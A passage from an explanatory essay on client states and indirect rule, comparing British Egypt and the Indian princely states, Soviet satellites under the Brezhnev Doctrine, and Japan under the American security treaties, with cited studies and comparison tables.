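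Egyptian ministers did not become docile at once under the Granville doctrine. In April The Spectator's *Nubar Pasha* complained that three prime ministers in turn had rebelled against British direction, and predicted that this "make-believe method of government" could not last long. The third, Nubar Pasha, was quarrelling with a British official, Clifford Lloyd, who soon left Egypt. According to a question to ministers in Hansard, Nubar had also refused to dismiss large numbers of Egyptian officials, partly because nobody knew how long the British would stay. An Egyptian politician who expected the occupation to end had good reason to avoid becoming too closely associated with it.

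The prediction was wrong. In 1893 a new khedive, Abbas Hilmi, appointed a prime minister without consulting Baring, by then Lord Cromer. Cromer objected, and Abbas had to accept a compromise candidate. When a member of Parliament asked in 1903 whether Granville's instruction still applied, the government replied that its policy had not changed. The protectorate remained veiled until Britain formally declared it in 1914.

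### The six questions under indirect rule

| Question | Large Indian states after 1858 | Northern Nigerian emirates | Egypt, 1882–1914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls defence? | Britain, which also limited the size of the princes' own forces | Britain | Britain, through a garrison and a British commander of the Egyptian army |
| Who controls foreign policy? | Britain | Britain | Legally the sultan and the khedive, but in practice Britain |
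| Who controls domestic government? | The prince, as long as Britain did not depose him | The emir, whom Britain appointed and a Resident supervised | Egyptian ministers, who had to take British advice on important matters |
| Who controls the economy and technology? | The prince set most taxes, but Britain claimed authority over railways and telegraphs | The emir collected taxes, and Britain ran the railway and the currency | A British adviser oversaw the budget, and foreign creditors had claims on the revenue |
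| Who controls public speech? | Mostly the prince, who often allowed little criticism | The emir and the Resident | Britain, which tolerated a lively and often hostile press until 1909 |
| Who controls the way out? | Britain | Britain | Britain, which kept putting off its departure |

Egypt's press was freer to attack the British than Finnish editors in the 1970s felt to attack the Soviet Union, although Finland governed itself and Egypt did not. Britain could tolerate hostile articles because it did not need Egyptians' approval to keep its troops in Cairo.

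Legal status was not enough to secure independence. *From Raj to Republic* reports general agreement that the Nizam of Hyderabad had possessed sovereignty before August 1947. When Britain left, Indian nationalist leaders dropped legal arguments over Hyderabad and appealed instead to demography, popular sovereignty and India's actual supremacy. India absorbed the state the following year.

### Did Indians fare better under princes?

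Economists have used India to test whether indirect rule left people better or worse off than direct British rule. A simple comparison would mislead, because the British tended to annex the better farmland. Iyer got around this problem by using the policy of Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, who refused to recognise adopted heirs and annexed states whose rulers died without a natural one. Whether a ruler died without a natural heir in those eight years was largely a matter of chance, and should affect how many schools his territory had in the 1980s only through annexation.

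The rulers of eight states, covering twenty modern districts, died without natural heirs in this period. Britain permanently annexed four of these states, covering sixteen districts. After controlling for geography, such a death raised a district's chance of coming under British rule by 67 percentage points and lowered the share of its villages with a middle school by 6.1 points. Because Britain did not annex all of these districts, Iyer divides 6.1 by 0.67 to estimate the effect of British rule itself, a reduction of 9.1 points.

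| Outcome | Effect of direct British rule | Average across districts |
|---|---|---|
| Villages with a middle school, 1981 and 1991 | 9.1 points lower | 24.9% |
| Villages with a basic health post, 1981 and 1991 | 5.3 points lower | 7.5% |
| Villages with a good road, 1981 and 1991 | 19.8 points lower | 43.4% |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births, 1991 | 26.9 higher | 80.0 |
| People below the poverty line, 1993 | 12.3 points higher | 31.5% |

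Iyer found that direct British rule had no significant effect on farm yields or on literacy after independence. Higher taxes did not explain the princely states' better services, but the threat that the British would remove a bad ruler may have. States where the British had deposed a ruler for misrule did no better than British districts, so the advantage came from states whose rulers had governed well enough to stay. Princes also stayed in power much longer than British administrators stayed in their posts. In 1936 two thirds of district officers in British India had been in their posts for less than a year.

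The evidence is weaker than the large effects suggest because it depends heavily on four annexed states. When Iyer compared districts only within the same modern Indian state, the effect of a ruler dying without an heir on a combined measure of public services shrank from 5.1 points to 1.3. As a check, she also examined such deaths after 1858, when they no longer led to annexation. These later deaths had no significant effect on the combined measure, which supports her method, but the affected districts had significantly fewer primary schools.

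The differences also did not last. Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, repeated the analysis with newer censuses and found no significant gaps in schools, health centres or roads by 2001. The estimated gap for middle schools was still 8 points that year, but it had fallen below 1 point by 2011. They credit Indian government programmes that aimed to give every area the same basic services. They also report that later studies disagree about the wider effects of direct rule. Some found less land inequality and more private investment in formerly British areas, but Kundu and Vats (2021) found investment 8 to 10 percent lower there.

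### Mamdani's critique

The Ugandan political scientist Mahmood Mamdani gave the best-known argument against indirect rule in *Citizen and Subject* (1996), a book about Africa. He argued that before colonial rule, councils and clans could restrain a chief, and unhappy subjects could move away. Colonial governments weakened these checks and gave the chief power to make rules, judge cases, collect taxes and punish people. Mamdani called the result "decentralised despotism" and blamed it for authoritarian rule in the countryside that continued after independence.

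Events in south-eastern Nigeria support his case. Many Igbo communities there had no powerful chiefs, so the British appointed some by official warrant. In late 1929 thousands of women, fearing a new tax, attacked the local courts and demanded the removal of these "warrant chiefs". Police and soldiers killed about fifty of the women.

Other historians think Mamdani overstates how much power the British could create. Thomas Spear argued in 2003 that a chief was useful to colonial officials only if people obeyed him, so he had to respect local ideas of legitimate rule. Frederick Cooper objected that Mamdani's model makes Africa look too uniform and leaves out the many ways Africans in towns and the countryside organised together. The emirs of Northern Nigeria, who inherited old courts and tax systems, did differ greatly from men who were chiefs only because the British had appointed them.

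Iyer's and Mamdani's findings can both be true. A prince who feared the Resident might build more schools than a British district officer who was about to move on, and still give his subjects no say in government. Neither work shows how these places would have developed without colonial rule, as Iyer acknowledges of her own. If British supervision explains why some princes governed well, their subjects' welfare depended on what the Resident chose to notice. When people claiming to represent those subjects approached Britain's Indian States Committee in 1928, it accepted written statements but declined to hear their grievances.

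## Soviet satellite states and the Brezhnev Doctrine

The Soviet Union replaced the governments of Eastern Europe with communist parties that owed it their power, whereas Britain had kept Indian princes on their thrones and supervised them. By 1949 communist parties ruled six satellite states: Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria.

### How Moscow controlled its allies

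Communists usually entered a coalition government, took the ministry that ran the police, and then used the police against their partners. In Hungary they accused leaders of the Smallholders Party, which had won the 1945 election, of conspiracy. In Poland they falsified the election of January 1947.

The economist Brada (1988), in *Interpreting the Soviet subsidization of Eastern Europe*, argues that installing these governments was the main act of coercion. Moscow could then use much less coercion because the new rulers shared many of its goals. Some were even keener on heavy industry than their Soviet teachers, and Romania quarrelled with Moscow because Soviet officials tried to slow the growth of its steel industry.

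Soviet leaders still intervened in the choice of party leaders. In July 1956 Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet deputy premier, went to Budapest to remove Hungary's hated leader, Mátyás Rákosi, and proposed Ernő Gerő as his successor. In *Sixty Years On*, the Hungarian historian Békés (2016) calls Gerő the worst possible choice because he shared the blame for Rákosi's crimes. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later admitted the mistake.

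Soviet officers also worked inside the satellites' armies and security police. Poland's defence minister from 1949 was a Soviet marshal of Polish descent, Konstantin Rokossovsky. Polish leaders tried to remove him in October 1956. Liu Shaoqi, a Chinese visitor, apparently called Rokossovsky's position "the central question" when the Soviet leadership discussed the crisis on 26 October, according to the *Working Notes from the Session of the CPSU CC Presidium* (1956). From 1955 the Warsaw Pact put the allied forces under a joint command, always headed by a Soviet officer. The Soviet Union also kept garrisons in several member countries. In July 1956 its commanders in Hungary drew up a secret plan, code-named Wave, to send tens of thousands of troops against unrest within three to six hours.

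Trade also made the satellites dependent on the Soviet Union. Comecon members exchanged goods under long-term agreements at fixed prices. Crane (1988) explains in *Soviet Economic Policy Towards Eastern Europe* that the Soviet Union was every satellite's largest customer and its main supplier of raw materials, oil and gas. Secure Soviet orders could hold back a country's technology. Brada cites a Hungarian factory that could make electronic telephone exchanges but went on producing an outdated rural model because the Soviets kept buying it. Its managers complained that these orders left them no capacity to modernise. A Hungarian economist replied that the managers were taking it easy, since the profits from a safe market could have paid for new equipment.

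### What the Brezhnev Doctrine said

Soviet leaders stated the limits of their allies' sovereignty most openly after they had invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968. On 26 September the party newspaper *Pravda* published an article by Kovalev (1968), *The International Obligations of Socialist Countries*. Kovalev wrote that socialist countries were free to choose their own path, as long as no decision damaged any of three things:

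- socialism in their own country
- the fundamental interests of the other socialist countries
- the workers' movement worldwide

The first condition made a country's domestic politics Moscow's business even if its foreign policy stayed the same. Kovalev dismissed the objection that the invasion was illegal, saying that law always serves a class and that the critics were applying "bourgeois law". He also argued that a socialist country outside the bloc would still owe its independence to Soviet military power. He concluded that Czechoslovak neutrality would be false self-determination and might bring NATO troops to the Soviet border.

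Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev, took up the argument in a speech to the Polish party congress in Warsaw on 12 November. He promised "strict respect for the sovereignty of all countries", in the translation published in *The Warsaw Treaty Organisation* (1980). But he also said that if hostile forces tried to return a socialist country to capitalism, the danger concerned every socialist country, not only its own people. He described military intervention as an exceptional step that only such a threat could justify. Brezhnev later denied that the doctrine existed, and the Soviet government renounced it only in 1989.

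The doctrine gave no test for when socialism was in danger. In practice Moscow decided, much as Britain had decided what paramountcy meant in India. Allied leaders had to work out what Moscow would tolerate from what had happened to their neighbours.

### Poland and Hungary in 1956

In October 1956 the Polish party chose a new leader, Władysław Gomułka, without asking Moscow. A furious Khrushchev flew to Warsaw while Soviet troops moved towards the city. Gomułka assured him that the planned reforms would endanger neither communist rule nor the unity of the bloc, and Khrushchev called off the intervention. Konstantin Rokossovsky, the Soviet marshal serving as Poland's defence minister, soon went back to the Soviet Union.

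The Hungarian crisis began on 23 October, when a huge crowd in Budapest demanded changes that went much further, including free elections. Security police fired on demonstrators, and Gerő asked for Soviet troops. Mikoyan alone opposed sending them, telling his colleagues, "Let the Hungarians restore order for themselves." The troops' arrival the next morning turned the protest into an uprising against them. Imre Nagy, a reforming communist, became prime minister and brought other parties back into government.

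People often say that Nagy provoked the final invasion by leaving the Warsaw Pact, but the dates don't support this.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October | The Soviet leadership agrees to withdraw its troops from Hungary if Nagy's government asks. |
| 31 October | It reverses this decision and prepares to crush the uprising. |
| 1 November | Nagy's government leaves the pact and declares Hungary neutral. |
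| 4 November | Soviet forces attack Budapest. |

The *Working Notes from the Session of the CPSU CC Presidium* (1956) for 31 October, taken by the party official Vladimir Malin, record Khrushchev's reasons for the reversal. He feared that the Western powers would see a withdrawal as weakness, and that his own party would not accept it. Britain and France had just attacked Egypt, and he expected them to "add Hungary" to their gains. Nagy had already told Soviet envoys that he wanted to leave the pact, which may have influenced Khrushchev, but the formal declaration came too late to do so. The Soviet ambassador, Yuri Andropov, wrote in his *Andropov Report, 1 November 1956* that Nagy was protesting against Soviet troops who were already entering the country.

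Some historians take the decision of 30 October as a sign that Moscow was briefly willing to let Hungary go. Békés argues that the offer always depended on Hungary remaining communist and staying in the bloc. Since Soviet leaders equated free elections with surrender, he thinks the Hungarians had gone beyond what Moscow would accept by 22 October, when students first demanded them. Mikoyan's position supports Békés. On 1 November he was still asking for another ten to fifteen days of negotiation, but the *Working Notes* for that day show that even he would not let Hungary leave the bloc.

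The fighting killed more than 2,000 Hungarians, and nearly 200,000 fled the country. The Soviets had secretly flown János Kádár to Moscow during the crisis, and the new government he led hanged Nagy in 1958.

### Czechoslovakia in 1968

Alexander Dubček, who became leader of the Czechoslovak party in January 1968, tried to avoid Nagy's fate. He repeatedly promised to keep Czechoslovakia in the Warsaw Pact and wanted the party to remain in power. But he let censorship lapse, and journalists began to criticise the party and the Soviet Union.

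In July the leaders of the Soviet, Polish, East German, Hungarian and Bulgarian parties sent Dubček a warning, which the Soviet news agency released as *The Warsaw Letter* (TASS, 1968). They claimed that hostile forces threatened to separate Czechoslovakia from the socialist countries, but all their demands concerned domestic politics. They told him to put the press, radio and television back under party control, stop the work of organisations that opposed socialism, and restore party discipline. They were especially angry that some party leaders had supported "The 2,000 Words", a manifesto that they took as a call for strikes and disorder.

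Soviet, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian troops invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August 1968. The ruling parties of those four countries and East Germany defended the invasion in a *Letter from the Central Committees* (1968). Although Dubček had not tried to leave the Warsaw Pact, Moscow objected that his party was losing control of the media. Moscow also feared losing its own control of the party, because a congress due in September would probably have removed the Soviets' strongest supporters.

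According to the Wilson Center's *Inching into and out of the "Prague Spring"*, Dubček remained in office until April 1969 because the invasion had failed to install the men Brezhnev preferred. Gustáv Husák then replaced him and oversaw a purge that became harsher than Husák had wanted. Soviet troops had left Czechoslovakia in 1945, but after the invasion they stayed for more than twenty years.

### Poland in 1980 and 1981

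Strikes in August 1980 forced the Polish government to recognise Solidarity, the bloc's first independent trade union. It grew to about ten million members in a country of 36 million. Its leaders knew what had happened in Budapest and Prague, and did not ask to leave the Warsaw Pact. But Solidarity still undermined the communist party's claim to represent the workers, because most of them had now joined an organisation the party did not control.

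Warsaw Pact leaders met in Moscow on 5 December 1980 to discuss the crisis in Poland. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania had condemned the invasion of Czechoslovakia, but he now urged the Poles to stop the discontent rather than dwell on its causes, according to the archive page for *Speech by Leonid Brezhnev* (1980).

The Soviets spent the next year pressing Polish leaders to suppress Solidarity themselves. On 13 December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who led both the party and the government, declared martial law, and his forces arrested thousands of people. Békés calls this the first success of the "Mikoyan doctrine", the approach Mikoyan had recommended for Hungary, in which local forces restore order instead of Soviet troops.

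Jaruzelski later said he had imposed martial law to prevent a Soviet invasion. Minutes of a Soviet leadership meeting three days earlier show that the leaders did not intend to send troops, even if Solidarity came to power. Historians disagree about how much Jaruzelski knew of this, and some evidence suggests he wanted a promise of Soviet help and failed to get one. If he did expect an invasion, the memory of the Soviet interventions of 1956 and 1968 led him to impose martial law even though Moscow was no longer willing to use its army.

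| Crisis | Had the party lost control? | Did the country try to leave the pact? | Who restored order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 1956 | No | No | Gomułka, after a bargain with Khrushchev |
| Hungary, 1956 | Yes | Yes, but after Moscow had decided to invade | The Soviet army |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Partly, above all over the media | No | The Soviet army and three allied armies |
| Poland, 1980–81 | Yes, over most of the workforce | No | The Polish army and police |

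### Different freedoms in different countries

Satellites that kept their ruling party secure could win concessions from Moscow. Romania got the most freedom in foreign policy. Soviet troops left in 1958, and Romania established relations with West Germany in 1967, kept its embassy in Israel after the Six-Day War, and refused to join the invasion of Czechoslovakia. At home, Ceaușescu ran one of the most repressive governments in the bloc, so Moscow had little reason to fear that Romanian communism was about to collapse.

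Hungary and Poland had more freedom at home. In 1968 Kádár's government stopped giving most state firms compulsory production targets and let some prices respond to supply and demand. Polish farmers left most of the collective farms in 1956 and later owned about three quarters of the farmland. The Catholic Church in Poland kept its own clergy, seminaries and a university, and remained a large organisation that the party did not run. Both governments supported Soviet foreign policy in return. Békés concludes that Moscow never allowed any ally to be relatively independent at home and abroad at the same time.

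### Who paid for the bloc?

Under Stalin, Eastern Europe clearly lost resources to the Soviet Union. By Tooze's rough comparison in *The Marshall Plan Revisited*, the United States put about $13 billion into Western Europe between 1948 and 1951, while the Soviet Union took some $14 billion out of Eastern Europe between 1948 and Stalin's death in 1953.

By the 1970s the money may have been flowing the other way. The economists Vanous and Marrese (1982), in *Soviet Subsidies to Eastern Economies*, argued that the Soviet Union was selling its allies cheap oil and paying too much for their manufactured goods. No budget recorded such a subsidy, so they had to estimate it. Crane describes their method:

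1. Divide the trade into six groups: machinery, arms, fuels, raw materials, food and consumer goods.
2. For each group, compare ruble prices inside the bloc with the dollar prices in Soviet trade outside it. This gives a separate exchange rate for each group.
3. Use these rates to convert Soviet exports to the satellites, and imports from them, into dollars.
4. Subtract the imports from the exports, after allowing for any trade imbalance in rubles. The remainder is the subsidy.

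Suppose the Soviet Union traded 100 rubles' worth of oil for 100 rubles' worth of machines. If the oil would have sold for $200 in the West and the machines for only $120, the Soviet Union gave up $80.

Oil mattered so much because, from 1975, Comecon set its prices by averaging world prices over the previous five years. When world prices rose quickly, the satellites paid much less than other buyers. Vanous and Marrese found that Poland paid 52 percent less for Soviet oil than for Western supplies, and charged the Soviets 149 percent more than Western customers for fishing trawlers. They put the total subsidy at an average of $5.8 billion a year from 1974 to 1978. Crane reports a later estimate of $110 billion for 1970 to 1984, in 1984 dollars.

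Most critics accept that there was a subsidy but think this figure is too high. The main dispute is over machinery, because nobody could say exactly how much worse an East German machine was than a West German one. The economist Dietz also found that, with Marrese and Vanous's exchange rates, Soviet terms of trade (the prices of exports relative to imports) would have improved more with Eastern Europe than with the West. That is implausible, because energy made up a larger share of Soviet exports to the West, and energy prices were soaring. Crane therefore treats the estimate as an upper limit.

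Economists also disagree about why Moscow accepted these prices. Vanous and Marrese saw them as payment for allegiance, including military bases and votes at the United Nations. Romania's treatment seems to fit, since on their figures it received practically nothing, and it had to buy Soviet oil at world prices in Western currency. But Brada thinks that any group of countries that favours trade among its members would produce a similar pattern. Machinery was scarce in Comecon and energy relatively plentiful, so countries that sold machinery gained and those that sold raw materials lost. Crane tested this and found that a country's energy supplies and capital per worker helped to predict its subsidy. He also points out that Poland's subsidy did not rise faster than those of quieter countries in 1980 and 1981, as it should have if Moscow was paying for allegiance.

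Crane's own explanation is more convincing for the 1970s. Moscow phased in oil price increases because sudden ones could have caused unrest, which Soviet troops might then have had to put down. Even so, by the mid-1980s the satellites were sending the Soviet Union almost 50 percent more goods than in 1975 for the same quantity of imports. A CIA analysis from the Gorbachev period describes Soviet oil pricing both as a squeeze on Eastern Europe and as an implicit subsidy to it, since prices were higher than before but still below world prices.

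Cheap oil didn't necessarily leave the satellites better off. Vanous and Marrese themselves thought that an independent Eastern Europe, free to reorganise its economy, would probably have been far more productive, and that the subsidy was unlikely to make up the difference.

### The six questions in Eastern Europe

| Question | Usual position, 1949–1989 | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls defence? | The Soviet Union, through the Warsaw Pact command and its garrisons | Romania had no Soviet troops after 1958 and kept more control of its army. |
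| Who controls foreign policy? | The Soviet Union | Romania |
| Who controls domestic government? | The local communist party, whose rule Moscow guaranteed | Moscow's influence over appointments varied, and Poland chose Gomułka without its approval. |
| Who controls the economy and technology? | The local party, within Comecon and with Soviet energy | Hungary introduced market reforms, Poland had private farms, and Romania moved much of its trade to the West. |
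| Who controls public speech? | The local party, through censorship | The Polish Church had its own voice, and Czechoslovak journalists had theirs for a few months in 1968. |
| Who controls the way out? | The Soviet Union | Albania, which had no border with the bloc, left the pact in 1968. |

### Why Finland was different

Finland also depended on the Soviet Union but kept its political system, largely because the Soviet army never occupied it. Occupation doesn't fully explain the difference, however. Soviet troops occupied eastern Austria for ten years after the war, yet Austria remained a democracy. They left Czechoslovakia at the end of 1945, and communists still took power there in February 1948.

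Control of the police and army helps explain both cases. Czechoslovak communists had won 38 percent of the vote in a free election in 1946. They held the interior ministry and the premiership, and a sympathetic defence minister kept the army out of the crisis. Austria's communists won only about 5 percent in 1945, and American, British and French troops held the country outside the Soviet zone. Finland, like Czechoslovakia, had a communist interior minister in early 1948, but its president could call on an army the communists did not control.

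After 1948 the difference between Finland and the satellite states became harder to reverse. Soviet troops left their Finnish base in early 1956, the year Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising. Khrushchev could tolerate a capitalist neighbour that stayed out of NATO, but Hungary would have been the first country in the bloc to abandon communism. During the crisis Soviet leaders worried that Czechoslovakia would collapse next, and students were already demonstrating in Romania. Finland had never had a communist government, so its elections did not set a precedent for removing one.

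The Brezhnev Doctrine applied only to countries that were already socialist, which made the distinction between Finland and the satellites explicit. Finnish leaders had to worry about how Moscow would react to a new cabinet or a trade agreement, but they did not need Soviet troops to stay in power. The satellites' rulers did, and most of them lost power within months after Moscow withdrew that protection in 1989.

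## Japan under American protection

Japan's post-war governments also had a foreign army in their country, but they relied on it to defend Japan rather than to keep themselves in power. American forces occupied Japan from 1945 to 1952 and then stayed under a treaty. The United States protected Japan and opened the American market to Japanese goods in exchange for bases and diplomatic support. Japan kept its own forces small and concentrated on economic growth. Scholars later named this bargain the Yoshida Doctrine, after Shigeru Yoshida, prime minister for most of the years from 1946 to 1954.

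### How Yoshida offered the bases

By early 1950 American military leaders wanted to keep bases in Japan after the occupation. General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, thought the request had to come from the Japanese. That May, Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida had his finance minister, Hayato Ikeda, secretly tell Washington that if the Americans hesitated to ask for bases, Japan would find a way to offer them. In July Yoshida told parliament that he opposed leasing bases to any foreign country. *The Yoshida Doctrine as a Myth* (Sugita, 2016) interprets this partly as a way to strengthen his bargaining position. The American negotiator, John Foster Dulles, soon drafted terms that allowed the United States "as much force as we wanted, anywhere we wanted".

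Rearmament was harder to agree on. MacArthur's staff had drafted Japan's 1946 constitution, whose Article 9 renounces war and armed forces. But after the Korean War began in June 1950, Washington wanted Japan to rearm. Yoshida later wrote that he had told Dulles in January 1951 that rearmament was neither possible nor desirable. Within days, however, his government secretly promised a force of 50,000, in addition to the police reserve MacArthur had already ordered. *Deconstructing the 'Yoshida Doctrine'* (Hoshiro, 2022) reports that even the leaders of Yoshida's party did not know about the promise.

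Sugita argues that Dulles accepted this modest figure because bases mattered more to Washington than Japanese troops, and because many American officials still distrusted Japan. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the British ambassador that the security treaty would protect other countries from Japan as well as protect Japan from the Soviet Union.

### The treaties of 1951 and 1960

Yoshida signed the first security treaty on 8 September 1951, the same day as the peace treaty that ended the occupation. The *Security Treaty Between Japan and the United States of America* (1951, in "The World and Japan" Database) provides that American forces "may be utilized" to defend Japan, which gave the United States the right to do so but no duty. Many Japanese considered the treaty unequal, and Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi negotiated a replacement, the *Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security* (1960,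 reproduced in full by United States Forces, Japan).

| Subject | 1951 treaty | 1960 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Japan | The United States could help but did not have to. | Each country would act against an attack on either of them in territory that Japan administered. |
| Unrest inside Japan | American troops could put down large riots that a foreign power had instigated, if Japan's government asked. | No such clause |
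| Bases for other countries | Japan needed American consent. | No such clause |
| Use of American bases | Japan had no say over operations elsewhere in the Far East. | The United States promised, in notes attached to the treaty, to consult Japan before certain uses. |
| Way out | The treaty ended only if both governments agreed that other arrangements could keep the area secure. | After ten years, either country could leave with one year's notice. |

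The new treaty did not oblige Japan to defend American territory. The United States had to consult Japan before making major changes to its deployments or equipment there, which the two governments understood to include bringing in nuclear weapons, and before launching combat operations from Japan for purposes other than Japan's defence. This requirement proved a weak check. During the Vietnam War, American ships and aircraft left Japanese bases for the war zone without consultation, because the two governments treated these departures as transfers and assumed that combat orders would come later. The Japanese government has never reported a formal consultation.

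Many Japanese feared that the 1960 security treaty would drag them into an American war. In May 1960 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi had police carry Socialist members out of parliament and passed the treaty without them. Enormous demonstrations followed, and President Dwight Eisenhower cancelled a visit. Kishi wanted to use Japanese troops against the protesters, but his defence minister refused. Nobody called in the American forces, although the 1951 treaty, which was still in effect, allowed the government to request their help against riots. In Hungary, by contrast, the ruling party had asked for Soviet troops on the first night of the 1956 uprising. Kishi resigned soon after the new treaty took effect.

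### What Japan refused

In October 1953 American officials asked Japan to build an army of about 345,000 in return for aid. Ikeda offered 180,000, and the two sides never settled on a number. Japanese politicians remembered this as a victory, but Hoshiro points out that President Eisenhower's administration was already deciding not to press Japan harder.

Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which Americans had written, gave Japanese leaders a lasting reason to refuse American requests. Japan sent no combat troops to Korea or Vietnam, while South Korea, another American client, had around 50,000 soldiers in Vietnam at the peak. Japan did take a small part in the Korean War while still under occupation, when Yoshida sent coast guard minesweepers. They cleared 27 mines in about two months, but one boat sank, killing a crew member. The government kept the operation secret for about thirty years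 because it may have violated Article 9. Japan also kept its forces out of the 1991 Gulf War and paid $13 billion instead.

Japan's low defence spending took longer to develop than the name "Yoshida Doctrine" suggests. By Hoshiro's figures, spending exceeded 2 percent of GDP only under Yoshida, when about half of it went towards the cost of American forces, and early in the next government. It fell to around 1 percent in the 1960s, and in 1976 the cabinet made 1 percent of gross national product (GNP) a formal ceiling. Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone dropped the ceiling in 1987, but spending stayed low. Chai's *Entrenching the Yoshida Defense Doctrine* puts it at 0.96 percent of GDP in 1995, or about 1.3 percent with military pensions.

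Japan also ran its own industrial policy. Its trade ministry rationed the foreign currency that firms needed for imports and decided which foreign companies could invest or license technology. IBM had to license its patents to Japanese competitors before it could manufacture computers in Japan. Business leaders wanted a large arms industry, but the finance ministry and the central bank blocked it because it would have used up scarce capital.

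Washington put up with Japanese protectionism because it feared that a poor Japan would become neutral or turn to the communists. It also bought about $500 million a year in goods and services from Japan for its forces, and these purchases covered much of Japan's trade deficit until 1961. The United States became less tolerant of Japan's protectionism in the 1980s, when Japanese chipmakers began to overtake American ones.

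### Where Washington had the last word

Yoshida wanted to keep Japan's old ties with China and gain an American guarantee, according to The Diplomat's *Intensifying China-US Rivalry Imperils the ‘Yoshida Doctrine’* (2023). But the US Senate still had to approve the peace treaty, and 56 senators had warned that they opposed Japanese recognition of communist China. In December 1951 Dulles brought Yoshida a draft letter promising to make peace with the Nationalist government in Taiwan instead. Yoshida signed it, and Japan kept the promise the following April. However, he got wording that limited the agreement to territory the Nationalists controlled, and Japanese companies continued trading with the mainland.

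In July 1971 President Richard Nixon announced that he would visit Beijing, giving Japan only minutes' warning. Japan had followed American policy on China for two decades, which had made Beijing hostile to it, and the United States reversed that policy without consulting Japan. Japan then recognised Beijing in September 1972, more than six years before the United States did.

While mainland Japan was a client state, Okinawa had far less freedom and was close to a colony. The peace treaty let the United States govern Okinawa and the neighbouring islands, leaving Japan only what diplomats called "residual sovereignty". An American general could annul local laws and dismiss officials. The army took farmland for bases, and in 1957 the authorities changed the election rules to remove the mayor of the capital, Naha, who had criticised them. The joint defence clause and the consultation rule in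 the 1960 treaty covered only territory that Japan administered, so neither applied to Okinawa. The United States stored nuclear weapons there and flew bombing missions to Vietnam from the island.

Prime Minister Eisaku Satō obtained Okinawa's return in 1972, but the American bases stayed. Okinawa has less than 1 percent of Japan's land but about 70 percent of the area that American forces use exclusively. In exchange for the return, Nixon also wanted limits on Japanese textile exports, which Satō privately promised in 1969. When Satō failed to persuade the textile industry, Nixon threatened to impose quotas under a wartime trade law, and Japan gave in.

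Japanese governments also misled their citizens about nuclear weapons. In 1967 Satō declared that Japan would not possess them, make them or allow them into the country, and he later shared the Nobel Peace Prize. But a confidential record from 1960 had let the United States maintain that nuclear-armed ships could visit without prior consultation, and Japanese governments chose not to challenge this. In 1969 Satō signed a secret minute with Nixon, promising a favourable answer if the United States asked to bring nuclear weapons back to Okinawa in an emergency. Governments denied such understandings until a Foreign Ministry inquiry examined them in 2009 and 2010. The inquiry confirmed a tacit agreement on ship visits but doubted that Satō's minute had bound his successors.

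American troops have special legal privileges as well. The 1960 agreement on their status exempts them from passport and visa rules, gives their ships and aircraft free use of Japanese ports and airports, and lets the United States return land without cleaning it up. American authorities have the first right to try soldiers for crimes committed on duty. Japan has that right for most other crimes against Japanese people, but if a suspect is in American custody, the United States can normally hold him until Japanese prosecutors bring charges. After three American servicemen raped a twelve-year-old girl in Okinawa in 1995, the United States agreed to consider earlier handovers in cases of murder and rape, but did not commit to making them.

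### Strategy or hindsight?

The political scientist Masataka Kōsaka began to restore Yoshida's reputation in the 1960s, praising him for resisting American demands and putting the economy first. Masashi Nishihara introduced the term "Yoshida Doctrine" in the late 1970s. The term spread in the 1980s, when members of the US Congress accused Japan of getting its security for free and one proposed that Japan pay the United States 2 percent of its GNP a year. Scholars could use the term to answer that Japan was following a strategy rather than just avoiding expense.

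Hoshiro calls this a rationalisation after the fact. Yoshida never announced a doctrine, expected Japan to have a proper army once it could afford one, and spent more of the country's income on defence than his successors did. Hoshiro also tested whether an American alliance or American troops reduced other countries' military spending between 1952 and 2000, and found no significant effect. That result conflicts with David Lake's finding that states under American authority spend less. But Hoshiro's model controls for each country's spending in the previous year, which can hide a gradual effect. If 95 percent of the previous year's level carried over (in logarithms), an alliance that eventually halved spending would cut it by only about 3 percent in its first year.

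Hoshiro is more convincing on economic growth. If Japan had spent 3 percent of GDP on defence instead of 1, and had taken the extra 2 percent entirely out of investment that earned a generous 25 percent return, growth would have been about half a percentage point lower each year. Growth averaged more than 9 percent at the time. Low defence spending helped, but it can't account for most of the boom.

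Sugita does not deny that Yoshida bargained well, but thinks he could do so only within limits Washington had set. This view fits the record best. Japan got its way on the size of its army, where American officials were divided, but lost on China, where the Senate could delay Japan's independence.

### Was Japan a client state?

The Australian historian Gavan McCormack (2013), in *Japan's Client State (Zokkoku) Problem*, defines a client state as a formally sovereign state that has "internalised the requirement to give preference to 'other' interests over its own". He argues that Japan chose to submit, that it pays whatever is necessary to keep its patron, and that its governments have had to lie to voters to do so. In a 2012 bestseller, the former diplomat Ukeru Magosaki claimed that American pressure had removed eight prime ministers who wanted more autonomy.

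McCormack shares much of Magosaki's view but questions his categories, since Magosaki counts both Kishi and Satō among the champions of autonomy. McCormack also notes that Britain and Australia defer to the United States in similar ways without having lost a war to it, so defeat and occupation cannot be the whole cause.

His main recent example is Yukio Hatoyama, who became prime minister in 2009 after promising to move the Futenma Marine base out of Okinawa. American officials insisted on an existing plan to rebuild it elsewhere on the island. Hatoyama gave in in May 2010 and resigned in June. American pressure clearly defeated his policy, but its role in his resignation is harder to establish, because he had also raised expectations without having another site, his coalition was breaking up, and he faced a scandal over political donations.

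The evidence of American interference is stronger for earlier decades. In 2006 the US State Department acknowledged that the CIA had secretly funded a few pro-American conservative politicians from 1958 and had tried to split the left-wing opposition. The conservatives would probably have won anyway, but voters did not know that a foreign government was paying some of the candidates.

If a client state is one that relies on a patron for security and bargains over the terms, Japan has been one since 1952. McCormack's definition also depends on whose interests Japanese leaders had in mind. Many of them wanted American protection for Japan's own sake, and voters could choose parties that did not want it. In the 2012 election only the Communists and the Social Democrats proposed to end or renegotiate the alliance, and neither had any chance of taking power. The secret agreements are the best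 evidence for McCormack's view, since a government confident of public consent would have had less reason to hide them.

### The price in 2026

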